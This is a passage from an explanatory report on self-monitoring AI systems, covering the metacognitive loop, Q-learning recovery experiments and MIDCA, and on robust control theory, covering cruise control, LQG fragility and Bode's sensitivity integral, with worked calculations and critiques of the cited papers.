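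As an invented example, suppose that before the move there was a 2% chance that the reward sensor was broken, a 10% chance that the Q values were out of date, and an 88% chance that neither was true, ignoring the possibility of both. An expected reward goes missing 90% of the time if the sensor is broken, 50% of the time if the Q values are out of date, and 1% of the time otherwise. Multiplying each initial probability by the corresponding chance of a missing reward gives 0.018, 0.05 and 0.0088, which add up to 0.0768. After one missing reward, the probability that the Q values are out of date is therefore 0.05 / 0.0768, or about 65%, and the probability of a broken sensor is about 23%. If the sensor then registered a reward elsewhere, a broken sensor would become much less likely.

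When a response fails, the loop lowers its belief in that response, adds any new indications and recalculates. In *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, Schmill, Josyula and colleagues show how this could help ALFRED. A user asks it to send "the Boston train" to New York. Several trains are in Boston, ALFRED sends the wrong one, and the user says "No". ALFRED's record of what the user wants now contains a contradiction. The loop diagnoses a fault in that record, so ALFRED deletes the older request and asks for a new command. The user repeats the original command, which produces another contradiction. This time the loop's likeliest diagnosis is a fault in ALFRED's procedure, including its assumption that any train in Boston would do, so ALFRED picks a different train.

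It's often hard to tell when a response has failed. A program that clears its Q values will collect little reward for a while, even if clearing them was the right decision. Schmill and colleagues were still working on this problem in 2008. They also concede that a Q-learner can fail and be repaired in so few ways that a programmer could easily anticipate them all and hard-code the responses. Finding out whether the general machinery is worth having would require testing it in a more complicated host system.

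### Which response comes first?

The 2008 paper has a rule for deciding which response to try first. It gives each response an expected cost:

expected cost = cost × (1 − p)

Here the host declares the cost, and p is the loop's belief that the response will correct the anomaly. The loop then tries the responses "in reverse order of their expected cost". This could mean either lowest first or highest first, and neither works well. Here are some invented figures for the moved reward:

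| Response | Cost | p | Cost × (1 − p) | Cost ÷ p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore more | 3 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Raise the learning rate | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Clear all Q values | 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 100 |
| Replace the reward sensor | 200 | 0.01 | 198 | 20,000 |

If the loop tries the fix with the lowest expected cost first, it clears all the Q values immediately, because a fix that is certain to work scores zero however much it costs. This costs the host 100 every time. If the loop instead explored first, then raised the learning rate, and cleared the Q values only if both failed, the average cost would be 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 × 100 = 41.4. The rule also ranks raising the learning rate above exploring, though exploring is twelve times as likely to work and costs only three times as much.

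If the highest expected cost comes first, the loop starts by replacing the sensor, which costs 200 and has a 1% chance of working.

The formula is wrong because it includes a response's cost only when the response fails, although the host incurs that cost either way. If the responses succeed or fail independently and the host tries them until one works, the average cost of trying response A before response B is A's cost plus (1 − A's p) × B's cost. Comparing this with the opposite order shows that A should come first whenever its ratio of cost to p is lower than B's. The last column of the table gives that ranking.

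Cox and Perlis (2011) instead have the loop choose the response with the highest expected utility. They don't give a formula, but a measure of utility could include the harm the anomaly does while it lasts. If the harm is slight, the host can first try responses that use few resources. If every failed attempt risks wrecking the machine, it may be right to start with the fix that is sure to work, even though it uses more.

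### Two hypotheses behind the design

The loop's designers assume that a system is easier to monitor than the world around it. Anderson and colleagues (2006) argue that the world is too large and changeable to model in full, and that nobody can know in advance which parts of it will matter. The system is smaller, and its designers know how to measure its performance. If a change in the world harms performance, the loop will detect the harm. The system may then have to examine the world, but with a specific question to answer, such as which of two conflicting beliefs is true.

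This argument has two weaknesses. The first, which Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, is that the loop can miss opportunities. If a larger reward appears in a region the agent avoids, its performance stays as expected and the loop finds no anomaly. The second is that a drop in performance can come too late to serve as a warning. In the tank game Bolo, one of the group's hosts discovers that armoured gun posts are dangerous when one destroys its tank. The game supplies a new tank, but a rover that drives off a cliff on Mars is lost. For dangers like that, a system has to monitor the world as well as its own performance.

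The design also relies on the idea that many different perturbations cause only a few kinds of failure. Schmill and colleagues propose that the ways a system can fail are finite "at some level of abstraction". That is trivially true, since at the highest level every failure belongs to the single category "something went wrong". Haidarian and colleagues make the stronger claim that the list of kinds of failure is short at some *useful* level of abstraction. A useful category must cover cases nobody foresaw and still help the system choose a repair.

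The destroyed tank and the wrong train show how hard it is for the same categories to fit different hosts and also guide recovery. The ontologies class each case first as an "unanticipated state change" and then as a model error, so two very different hosts can share categories. But "model error" gives little guidance on what to do next. The tank's program found what to do using a more specific procedure that its programmers had supplied. It compared successful and failed attempts to capture gun posts, identified armour as the difference, looked for an action that would reduce the armour, and found that shooting would.

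There is some evidence that the loop can be reused. Perlis and Cox report that their team attached a prototype of the general loop to robots, a simulated air traffic control system and a dialogue system. However, preparing the ontologies for dialogue alone took a lot of work, as the team reviewed research on conversation and ran experiments in which people talked to chatbots. In the earlier paper on domain-neutral metacognition, Anderson and colleagues also left open whether the strengths of the links between concepts would carry over from one host to another or each host would need its own.

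### Aren't the responses written in advance too?

Haidarian and colleagues grant that their approach may seem to "push the problem into another form", replacing one list of contingencies with another, because somebody still has to write the first expectations, the failures and the responses. They reply that a few general strategies apply to almost any anomaly. A system can try again, check its data or equipment, make small random changes, start training, ask for help, ignore the problem, give up or shut down. They say that fault detection in engineering tends to rely on much more specific fixes.

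This reply is partly right. A stuck robot can make small random movements without any concept of a fence. But a general strategy can be the wrong one, and choosing well requires knowledge of the particular case. The Grand Challenge vehicle at the fence was already trying again, and its team eventually had to shut it down to keep its motors from burning out.

Designers don't have to write every expectation by hand. Paisner, Perlis and Cox used the A-distance, a statistical measure of how much two sets of observations differ, to detect anomalies. They added an algorithm that builds a network of normal and anomalous states, and found that this improved detection. A designer using such a method doesn't have to predict each value, but still has to decide which observations the system should compare.

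The objection applies most directly to the loop. Anderson and Perlis describe it as the one part of the system that doesn't adapt, and leave the possibility of training it for later work. If a perturbation damages the loop, nothing in their design repairs it.

Anderson and Perlis also argue that noticing a problem is useful even when the system can't diagnose it, because the system can still ask for help or work on something else. Anderson and colleagues (2006) add that a system could move into a safe state and call for help, which they thought would often be a significant improvement on existing systems. This is a good argument where a safe state exists and somebody can answer the call. ALFRED usually has a user at the keyboard, but the lost satellite had nobody to ask until it turned back towards Earth.

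The Mars rover in Anderson and Perlis's story would be somewhere in between, since its radio signals take 22 minutes to reach Earth. They imagine what it could do with a metacognitive loop. The rover notices that it labels too many rocks "unknown", so it tests itself on rocks whose types it already has on record, and classifies them all correctly. Its classifier is therefore working, and the fault may lie in its categories. It sorts the unknown rocks into four groups and sends the data to Earth. Scientists reply that two of the groups are the same kind of schist, one is another known rock, and one is new to science. The rover then retrains on the three corrected categories.

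The rover's designers would have had to supply the expectation about unknown rocks, the self-test and the sorting method, but they could have done so without knowing what rocks were on Mars. Anderson and Perlis said in 2005 that such a rover was beyond the state of the art, though they thought much of what it needed was possible with existing technology.

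## Did recovery by self-monitoring work in experiments?

Anderson and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on the metacognitive loop in 2006, using Q-learners, programs that learned to find rewards on a grid of squares. They changed the rewards without warning and compared an ordinary Q-learner with five that monitored themselves. The best of the five improved performance after a change by about 7% on average. Monitoring helped a lot after big changes, but after small ones some of the monitored learners did worse than the ordinary one.

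### Q-learning

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and learns from numerical rewards which ones to repeat. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. Each entry estimates the future reward from taking that action in that state, giving less weight to later rewards. On the grid, each square is a state, and the agent can move in four directions.

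After each step, the program corrects the entry for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the square the agent has reached, and max Q(s′, b) is the highest entry for any action b from that square. The expression in brackets is the gap between what the action now seems to be worth and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap to close in each update, and the discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. Anderson and colleagues set α to 0.5 and γ to 0.9.

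Suppose every entry starts at 0 and the agent steps from square B into a corner worth 10. If the trip ends there, the entry for that step becomes 0.5 × 10 = 5. The next time the agent moves from square A to square B, it receives no reward, but the best entry at B is now 5, so the entry for moving from A to B becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Further trips extend the positive entries back across the grid.

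The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε, here 0.05, it takes a random action to find out what other squares contain. Q-learning eventually finds the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, if the world never changes, and stays close to the best policy if the world changes slowly. A Q-learner can therefore recover from some changes without a monitor, and the experiment tested whether adding one would improve its recovery.

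### The grid and its changes

The grid was eight squares by eight, with one reward in square (1, 1) and another in the opposite corner, (8, 8). Whenever the agent reached a reward, the program moved the agent to a random square without a reward. The agent had 10,000 steps to learn a good policy. Then the values of the two rewards suddenly changed, and the agent continued for another 10,000 steps.

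The experimenters tested 22 such changes, running each one 20 times and averaging the results. The mildest change swapped rewards of 19 and 21, and the most severe swapped a reward of 10 with a penalty of −10.

An agent's score was its average reward per step divided by an ideal average for the same rewards. For example, with a reward of 10 in one corner and −10 in another, the first corner is on average seven steps from a random starting square, so the ideal is 10/7, or about 1.43 points per step. A score of 0.6 would mean about 0.86 points per step. An agent that sometimes acts at random can't reach a score of 1.

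Anderson and colleagues estimated the size of each change with a formula:

degree = T/16 + 3V⁺ + V⁻

T is the number of squares from which the agent should now head for the other corner. V⁺ is 1 if a penalty has become a reward, V⁻ is 1 if a reward has become a penalty, and each is otherwise 0. Swapping 10 and −10 changes the correct direction in all 64 squares (the formula counts the corners too), so its degree is 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8. Swapping 19 and 21 has a degree of 0.

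The ordinary Q-learner's average score after the change had a correlation of −0.85 with the degree, so it generally did worse after changes of a higher degree. But this result is partly due to the formula, because the experimenters gave V⁺ a weight of three to reflect the trouble a Q-learner has finding a reward where there used to be a penalty. If 10 and −10 become 25 and 5, for example, the change has a degree of 3, even though the agent should still head for the same corner from every square by the paper's own measure of ideal reward. The degree therefore measures how hard a change should be for a Q-learner, as well as how much the world has changed.

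### Restarting and exploring

The simplest monitor checked whether the agent received the rewards it expected. If the expectations were violated three times in a row, the monitor cleared the table, and the agent started learning again from scratch.

Restarting worked well after the most severe change. The ordinary Q-learner's table still led it to the wrong corner and had to be corrected one entry at a time, while the restarted agent had no such entries to correct. After the swap of 19 and 21, however, the old table was still nearly right, so the restarted agent had discarded a good policy and did much worse than the ordinary one until it learned another. Across all 22 changes, the ratio of the restarting agent's score to the ordinary agent's correlated at 0.79 with the degree of change.

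A more sensitive monitor counted an anomaly if a reward had an unexpected value, if the agent took three times as long as expected to reach one, or if average reward per step fell to 85% of the expected level. It reacted faster to big changes but overreacted to minor problems. Some agents went through three or four policies in a single run, although the experimenters had changed the rewards only once.

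Two other versions used the sensitive monitor but kept the table, and after three anomalies they explored more by raising ε from 0.05 to 0.8. One held it there for 2,000 steps, and the other lowered it steadily back to 0.05 over the same period.

The last version rated the severity of each of the three anomalies and used the total to choose its response. If the total was more than 7, it cleared the table. Otherwise it raised ε by a tenth of the total and let ε fall back over 2,000 steps. It always rated a late reward or a low average 2. It rated an unexpected reward value between 1 and 4, giving a 4 when a penalty had become a reward or a valuable reward had become a penalty.

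When 19 and 21 are swapped, for example, each unexpected value is rated 1. Three of them total 3, so the agent raises ε by 0.3 and keeps its table. If the agent expects 35 three times and gets 15, each surprise is rated 3, for a total of 9, so the agent clears the table. To prevent overreaction, this version ignored repeated signs of lateness or low reward within 50 steps, and waited 2,000 steps after each response before making another.

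| Version | Response after three anomalies | Average score after the change | Score in the last 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learner | None | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple restart | Clear the table | 0.545 | Not reported |
| Sensitive restart | Clear the table | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | Set ε to 0.8 for 2,000 steps | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | Set ε to 0.8, then reduce it over 2,000 steps | 0.526 | 0.66 |
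| Graded response | Clear the table or explore more, depending on severity | 0.567 | Not reported |

The graded version had the best average. Both exploring versions scored below the ordinary Q-learner overall but above it by the end. Random steps reduce the agent's reward while it is taking them, but they make its Q-table more accurate.

The ranking therefore depends on when the experiment stops. The steady explorer averaged 0.510 per step over 10,000 steps, for a total of 5,100, against 5,300 for the ordinary Q-learner. By the end it was gaining on the Q-learner by 0.10 per step, so it would have caught up after another 2,000 steps if it had kept that up. It might eventually have overtaken the graded version too, but the paper doesn't give that version's score for the last 2,000 steps.

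### A penalty that becomes a reward

An agent that has learned to avoid a penalty is unlikely to notice when the penalty turns into a reward. Suppose one step into the −10 corner has lowered the entry for that step to −5. The other actions from the same square now look better, so the agent will enter the corner again only if it takes that step at random. With ε at 0.05 and four possible actions, this happens on one in 80 visits to a neighbouring square.

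Two of the 62 squares without rewards are next to the corner. An agent that wandered evenly over the grid would be on one of those two squares on one step in 31, and would enter the corner about once every 31 × 80 = 2,480 steps, which is a quarter of the time left after the change.

The simple monitor also has trouble when a reward becomes a penalty. It needs three surprises, and the third can take a long time to occur. Anderson and colleagues note that the agent won't visit the new penalty more than twice except by chance. This is probably because the corner can be entered from only two squares. One bad visit from each square lowers the entry for that move from about 10 to 10 + 0.5 × (−10 − 10) = 0, and the agent then prefers other moves that still have positive entries.

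The sensitive monitor avoids this problem by timing the rewards. If the agent normally needs seven steps to reach a reward, 21 steps without one count as an anomaly, wherever the agent is.

The graded version sometimes underestimated these changes. Three anomalies for late rewards or low averages add up to only 6, so the agent explores more but keeps a table it would do better to clear. After the biggest changes, the graded version could do worse than the sensitive restart. Anderson and colleagues suggest making the agent visit particular squares, or perhaps all of them, after an anomaly, regardless of its policy. The agent would then find the new reward quickly, but this is only sensible where one more visit to an old penalty does no lasting harm.

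### When does monitoring pay?

Monitoring has a net benefit when D × V > F × I, where D is the number of correct detections, V is the gain from each, F is the number of false alarms and I is the loss from each. With the sensitive restart, an agent that goes through four policies in a run has restarted three times. If one restart was a response to the real change, the other two were false alarms, so monitoring helps only if the correct restart gains more than twice what each false alarm loses.

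Suppose the monitor raises two false alarms and each loses 300 points. If the correct restart gains 2,000 points after a big change, the net gain is 1,400 points. If it gains only 400 after a moderate change, the net loss is 200. After the swap of 19 and 21, V is negative because even a correct detection makes the agent discard a good table.

Whether self-monitoring helps also depends on how often the world changes, because false alarms accumulate even when nothing changes. If two false alarms occur every 10,000 steps and the world changes once every 100,000, there will be 20 false alarms for each change. They would lose 6,000 points, far more than the 2,000 gained from detecting the change. In the experiment, every run contained a change and scoring began at that moment, so the scores left out any reward lost to earlier false alarms.

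The paper also gives a fuller formula, which includes the cost of running the monitor:

(P − F × I + D × V) × K/R

P is the performance of the system without a monitor, R is the resources used, and K is the value of a unit of performance relative to a unit of resources. (The paper calls K "Q", but it has nothing to do with Q values.)

The formula contradicts the paper's own example. In that example, one system produces 1 unit of performance from 1 unit of resources, and another produces 2 from 10. Performance is worth $1.00 a unit and resources cost $0.10 a unit, so K is 10. The paper concludes that the second system is worth twice as much as the first. But the formula gives 1 × 10/1 = 10 for the first and 2 × 10/10 = 2 for the second, so the first scores five times higher. Changing K wouldn't reverse the order, because both results are multiplied by it. The paper's ratio of 1 to 2 compares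 performance alone and leaves out the cost of resources.

Subtracting the cost of resources fixes the problem. The first system is worth $1.00 − $0.10 = $0.90, and the second $2.00 − $1.00 = $1.00. The second is slightly better at these prices, but the first would be better if resources cost more than about 11 cents a unit. Similarly, a monitor is worth running when the value of D × V − F × I exceeds the cost of the extra resources. The mistake doesn't affect the grid results, because those monitors needed almost no extra computing.

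### How strong is the evidence?

The experiment shows that an agent can recover faster from a big change by noticing that its rewards aren't what it expected and starting again. It is much weaker evidence about changes that designers haven't foreseen, because all 22 changes altered the values of rewards and every monitor tracked rewards. No test moved a reward, blocked a path or broke a sensor. The agent had no warning, but the people who chose what to monitor and set the thresholds knew what kind of change was coming.

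They also designed the graded version after seeing how the others performed on the 22 changes, then scored it on the same changes, so some of its advantage may come from fitting the response to the test. Testing it on new changes would have shown how much.

The comparison also lacked a rival method for detecting change. Anderson and colleagues discuss a 2003 system by Tsumori and Ozawa that detects when a known environment returns and recalls a stored policy for it, but they didn't test it. The only baseline was a Q-learner with fixed settings that explored on 5% of its steps. The steady explorer's strong finish suggests that this may have been too little, and a higher rate might have helped without any monitor. Including an agent that restarted on a fixed schedule would also have shown how much of the gain came from detecting the change.

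The overall scores depend on the mix of changes. Restarting helps after big changes and hurts after small ones, so a test with more small changes would have made restarting look worse. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, and the difference between 0.545 and 0.546 is too small to mean much.

Anderson and colleagues chose a simple world because they assumed that recovery gets harder as the world gets more complex. If so, a problem that appears on a small grid should be common elsewhere. This is a reasonable argument that the problem is real, but it doesn't show that the remedy will scale. The agent could relearn a table of 256 entries within the experiment, but a robot that cleared everything it had learned might be useless for months.

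In one respect, though, the test made it harder for the monitor to show a benefit, because the Q-learner never stopped learning and would eventually have adjusted by itself. Many systems don't learn while in use, and random exploration can be disastrous in some environments. Anderson and colleagues expect monitoring to matter more for such systems, since nothing else would correct them. That seems right, but the experiment didn't include a system of this kind.

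They also ran similar tests on two other learning methods, SARSA and prioritized sweeping. Both were about as sensitive to changes as Q-learning, so the paper concludes that the loop would help them just as much, but it doesn't report scores for monitored versions.

A later summary by the same group is less favourable to the graded response. Haidarian and colleagues write that a "somewhat smarter" monitor beat ordinary learners overall but did worse after mid-range changes, whereas the 2006 paper reports that the graded version matched or beat the ordinary Q-learner in all cases. The two accounts may describe different versions, since the later one mentions a monitor that could also choose to do nothing.

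### The tank game and the rover

Perlis and Cox say that the loop improved performance in every system the group tried it on, including the tank game Bolo and a robot navigation system. They give no figures for either.

The tank's program discovered by trial and error that shooting a gun post reduces its armour. But Haidarian and colleagues don't say how many games the program won, how many tanks it lost, or how it compared with the same player without a monitor.

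The simulated Mars rover was meant to be a harder test than the grid. Schmill and colleagues gave it seven actions and a mix of eight sensors and state variables. Experimenters could block a route between two points or make a sensor malfunction. The simulation was running by 2008, but the paper describes no trials. Perlis and Cox later describe software for disturbing the rovers' world and scoring their progress, but report no scores. They also mention search-and-rescue robots that respond to a rise in collisions by adjusting their speed, planning time and distance from obstacles, but don't say whether the robots then had fewer collisions.

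### MIDCA

The group's next project was MIDCA, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture. One cycle perceives the world, sets goals, plans and acts, while the other monitors and adjusts the first cycle's reasoning. MIDCA's published experiments include more measurements, but they don't isolate the benefit of self-monitoring.

Paisner, Perlis and Cox tested detection but not recovery in *Symbolic Anomaly Detection and Assessment Using Growing Neural Gas*. They simulated a delivery service with trucks and planes, and created anomalies by taking away the planner's ability to unload one or the other. Their detector, which set its own threshold from normal data, did slightly worse than the best threshold chosen by hand. This is still encouraging for detection, because choosing the best threshold required knowing which data were anomalous, and nobody would know that in advance in a real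 deployment.

In *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems*, Paisner, Cox and colleagues (2014) also tested a response. Their agent built houses out of blocks while a hidden arsonist set some of them on fire. One version pursued only the goals it was given, a second could also generate goals to put out fires, and a third could explain the fires and set itself the goal of catching the arsonist. Paisner and colleagues report that their approach did better than a less flexible one under certain conditions.

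Catching the arsonist is a better response than fighting one fire after another, but the agent didn't have to work out that arson was possible, because its memory already contained an explanation pattern for it. Its list of actions also included "apprehend", and the programmers had given fires priority over building. The agent was monitoring the world, and the experiment did not test the cycle that monitors reasoning.

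*Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes the first complete version of that second cycle. Its agent tends a simulated garden, killing invasive plants with herbicide and preserving native ones. The agent's knowledge doesn't include the fact that the spray also kills plants in neighbouring squares. When a native plant dies, the first cycle fails to explain the death. The second cycle detects this failure and matches it to a stored pattern, which attributes it to incomplete knowledge of spraying. It then sets a goal to learn more and runs a rule-learning program, which might add a rule such as "spraying a square kills any plant directly north of it".

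The experimenters compared this agent with one that only planned and sprayed. They ran 2,000 trials, using 100 random gardens for each number of goals from 1 to 20, with a 75 to 25 ratio of native to invasive plants. The learning agent achieved more of its goals. It also did so in another 2,000 trials with a 60 to 40 ratio, but its lead was smaller because fewer native plants happened to grow next to invasive ones.

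The other agent could neither learn nor reject a harmful goal, so it would have kept killing native plants no matter how long the trials lasted. A fairer comparison would have used an agent that learned the effects of spraying directly from the dead plants, without monitoring its own reasoning. Cox and colleagues consider such a comparison problematic because they regard deliberate, goal-driven learning as metacognitive in itself. But without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the benefit of monitoring from the benefit of learning.

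The garden also contained no perturbation in Anderson and Perlis's sense. The herbicide had spread to neighbouring squares from the start, so the agent was correcting a mistake it began with and had no earlier level of performance to recover.

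## How does robust control deal with change?

The metacognitive loop adjusts a system after a change has reduced its performance. In robust control, a branch of engineering that took shape around 1980, designers do most of the work beforehand. They state how far the real system may differ from their model of it, then prove that one fixed controller will cope with every difference within that limit. The controller relies on feedback: it measures a result and uses the error to correct the next action, without diagnosing what changed.

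### Feedback on a hill

Cruise control measures a car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and adjusts the throttle. Caltech's *Cruise control* (Murray and Åström, 2019) traces it to a 1958 option on the Chrysler Imperial and identifies the changing slope of the road as the main disturbance.

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h when it reaches a hill that would slow it to 80 km/h with the throttle fixed. A simple controller opens the throttle in proportion to the error e, the amount by which the speed has fallen below 100 km/h. Each 1 km/h of error adds enough power to recover 9 km/h, so the car settles where e = 20 − 9e. The error is then 2 km/h, and the car climbs at 98 km/h.

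The controller has no information about the hill, so it would respond the same way to a headwind or a heavy trailer that slowed the car by the same amount. The designer doesn't need an exact model of the engine either. With a worn engine that recovers only 6 km/h for each 1 km/h of error, the remaining error is 20/7, or about 2.9 km/h. With a powerful engine that recovers 12 km/h, it is 20/13, or about 1.5 km/h. Every engine between these two gives an error between 1.5 and 2.9 km/h, so the designer doesn't have to test each one to know the range.

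A better controller keeps opening the throttle for as long as the car is too slow. *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (Csete and Doyle, 2002) shows that this method, called integral feedback, eventually reduces the error to zero if the loop is stable. This holds for a constant disturbance of any size and for wide variations in the strength of the actuator (here the engine).

Stability is the hard part, because engines take time to respond. Suppose the car's speed is swinging above and below 100 km/h, and each correction takes effect half a cycle late. Extra power meant to correct a low speed then arrives when the car is already going too fast. If the late correction is larger than the error that caused it, each swing is bigger than the last. Without cruise control, the car would slow down on the hill, but its speed would not swing like this.

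### Margins and uncertainty sets

Engineers traditionally use two margins to measure how close a control loop is to instability. The gain margin is how much stronger or weaker the loop's response could become before its oscillations grew. The phase margin is how much extra lag the loop could tolerate, as a fraction of a cycle, at the frequency where a correction is as large as the error. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) gives the usual requirements for aircraft as 6 decibels of gain (a factor of two in either direction) and 45 degrees of phase (an eighth of a cycle).

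One of Grauer's models of the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, has a phase margin of 39.2 degrees at 9.1 radians per second. A full cycle at that frequency lasts 0.69 seconds, so an added delay of about 75 milliseconds would make the loop unstable.

Each margin measures tolerance to a change in only one thing. A loop with good gain and phase margins can still fail after a small change in both gain and phase at once, as Grauer points out. Robust control addresses this by considering a set of possible systems. The designer starts with a nominal model, the best single description of the system, and puts an uncertainty set around it. For example, the set might contain every car whose response differs from the model's by less than 50% at every frequency. Designers do this because mathematical models of a system are almost never perfect, as Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain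 in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*.

The designer can prove stability for the whole set using the small-gain condition, under which a loop of stable parts is stable if the product of the gains around it is below one. A part's gain is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal.

Suppose the nominal loop is stable and its peak gain from reference to output is 2, so that moving the set speed up and down by 1 km/h at the worst frequency would make the car's speed swing by 2 km/h. Suppose also that the model's relative error is 40%. If an unexpected swing of 1 km/h enters the loop, the controller's reaction produces a swing of up to 2 km/h in the part of the speed that the model predicts. The model is wrong by 40% of that, which creates a new unexpected swing of up to 0.8 km/h. The next is at most 0.64 km/h, and the swings keep shrinking, so together they add up to at most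 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 km/h.

With an error of 60%, the factor is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the swings can grow. The limit is therefore

relative error × 2 < 1

so the model may be wrong by any relative error below 50% without loss of stability, as long as the error doesn't itself involve an unstable response. This covers a car that responds up to 1.5 times as strongly as the model, one that responds only just over half as strongly, and one whose response lags by up to 29 degrees. It also covers combinations of these, provided that the total error stays below 50%.

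The condition is cautious because it assumes that every error has the worst possible timing, so a car with an error of 60% may still be stable. The designer can also set a different limit at each frequency. Cars barely respond to rapid movements of the throttle, so the closed loop's gain at high frequencies might be only 0.2. The loop would then tolerate any model error below 500% at those frequencies, which is a wide margin for vibrations that nobody modelled.

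### An optimal controller with almost no margin

In the 1960s and 1970s, many engineers designed controllers by optimisation instead of by checking margins. The best-known method was linear quadratic Gaussian control, or LQG. It assumes a linear model with random (Gaussian) noise and finds the controller that minimises, on average, a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. A Kalman filter estimates whatever the sensors don't measure directly, and the controller acts on those estimates.

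In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström attribute the method's popularity to its automated procedure and its use in aircraft and the space programme, where good models were often available. They add that the version without a filter, which measures every variable directly, stays stable if the gain halves or rises without limit, and tolerates 60 degrees of extra phase lag.

Engineers wondered whether the full method had a similar guarantee. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle proved that it has none. His counterexample was a small unstable system with two state variables, one control input and one noisy measurement. Let m be the actuator's real strength divided by its strength in the model. The optimal controller can keep the system stable only if

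1 + (1 − m) × d × f > 0

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The designer chooses q, the penalty on errors relative to control effort, and σ is the strength of the noise that the model assumes is disturbing the system. Rearranged, the condition says that m must be less than 1 + 1/(df).

If q and σ are both 1, d and f are both about 4.24, and an actuator 5.6% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. If q and σ are both 10,000, d and f are about 102, and an actuator only 0.01% stronger than expected does the same. A designer can make the margin as small as they like by raising q and σ further, and each controller is still optimal for its model.

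LQG optimisation gives no weight to the chance that the model is wrong. The filter predicts the system's behaviour using the actuator's nominal strength, and the controller reacts strongly to those predictions, so a tiny mismatch can lead to errors that keep growing. Doyle proved that a controller can be optimal for its assumed model and still be extremely fragile. His result doesn't mean that every LQG controller is fragile, and he noted that designers could test the margins of each one. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which makes it worse for the assumed model but possibly safer for the real system.

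Robust control methods choose a controller by its worst result across the uncertainty set instead of its average result under one model. Worst-case training in machine learning uses the same idea.

### Bode's integral

Even the best controller can't suppress disturbances at every frequency. The reason is a result that the engineer Hendrik Bode published in the 1940s, and it concerns a quantity called sensitivity:

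S = 1/(1 + L)

L is the response once around the loop, from the error to the correction. In the hill example, L was 9, so S was 1/10 and the controller cut a loss of 20 km/h to 2 km/h. That calculation applied to a steady slope. On a road with many small rises and dips, the corrections arrive late, and S can exceed 1. The controller then makes the car's speed vary more than it would with a fixed throttle.

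Frazzoli (2011), in *Bode Integral*, states the result for a linear loop with one input and one output that is stable once the controller is working. If L falls off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies ω, then

∫₀^∞ ln |S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable poles)

An unstable pole is a rate at which the system would diverge without control, and only its real part counts. If L falls off only as fast as 1/ω, the right-hand side is smaller and can be negative, so the trade-off is milder. L rarely falls off this slowly in real loops, because sensors and actuators add lags.

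For a stable system such as a car, the right-hand side is zero. Wherever S is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so S must be above 1 at other frequencies. Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size across a band 1 radian per second wide. This contributes ln 0.1, or about −2.3, to the integral, which amplification elsewhere must offset. If the controller spreads that amplification evenly over a band 10 radians per second wide, disturbances there grow by a factor of e^0.23, or about 1.26. With only 2 radians per second available, the factor is about 3.2.

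In a lecture first given in 1989, Stein (2003), an engineer at Honeywell, compared the integrated logarithm to dirt. A designer who digs a hole at one frequency has to pile up the dirt at another. Stein argued that the designer can't in practice spread the dirt unnoticeably thin over an infinite range of frequencies, because the loop would have to follow its model precisely at very high frequencies, and no hardware does. He used the term "available bandwidth" for the range of frequencies over which the hardware does follow its model precisely.

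Feedback that stabilises an unstable system must amplify disturbances at some frequencies. For example, a stick balanced upright on a hand has an unstable pole of √(g/length), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Stein put a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. If it is 12, the lowest sensitivity a person can maintain across that bandwidth is e^(π × pole/12), which is 2.3 for a one-metre stick and 5.2 for a 25-centimetre one. At 10 centimetres it is 13, so tiny errors of the hand become large ones and the stick falls.

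Stein applied the same calculation to the X-29, whose unstable pole was as high as 6 radians per second. With an available bandwidth of 40 radians per second, the peak sensitivity had to be at least about 1.75. The best phase margin in his design was 35 degrees, short of the 45 required by the military specification. Several design teams had argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, and Stein thought a short calculation at the start would have prevented this. The aircraft eventually flew under a special exemption.

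Grauer's re-examination supports the general lesson but not the precision. Stein's figure of 40 for the available bandwidth was about right, but he had attributed it to the airframe and the computers, and Grauer traced it mainly to the actuators and the control law. One part of the control law had raised the bandwidth from about 25 to 40. The figure therefore depends partly on the design, so it is weak evidence that no design could do better. For the X-59, a newer NASA jet, an estimate from the hardware alone was too optimistic. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but that engineers should still check margins on detailed models.

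### "Robust yet fragile"

Doyle and several co-authors later argued that complex systems in general gain robustness to some changes by becoming fragile to others. Csete and Doyle call Bode's result a law of "conservation of fragility" and say such trade-offs presumably constrain evolution as well as engineering. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) treats the combination of robustness and fragility as one of the most important features of complexity, not an accident of evolution or design.

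The main model behind this thesis, from Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, is an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each empty or planted with a tree. A spark lands on one square and burns every tree connected to it. The designer knows where sparks are most likely and arranges the trees so that as many as possible survive on average. The best layouts have small patches of trees where sparks are common and large patches where they are rare, with empty squares between them as firebreaks. On average, more than 90% of the grid still has trees after the fire.

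One misplaced tree can let a fire cross a firebreak. If the sparks start landing evenly across the forest, they will often hit the large patches, which the designer left undivided because fires there seemed unlikely. A randomly planted forest yields much less, but it doesn't depend on the pattern of sparks in this way.

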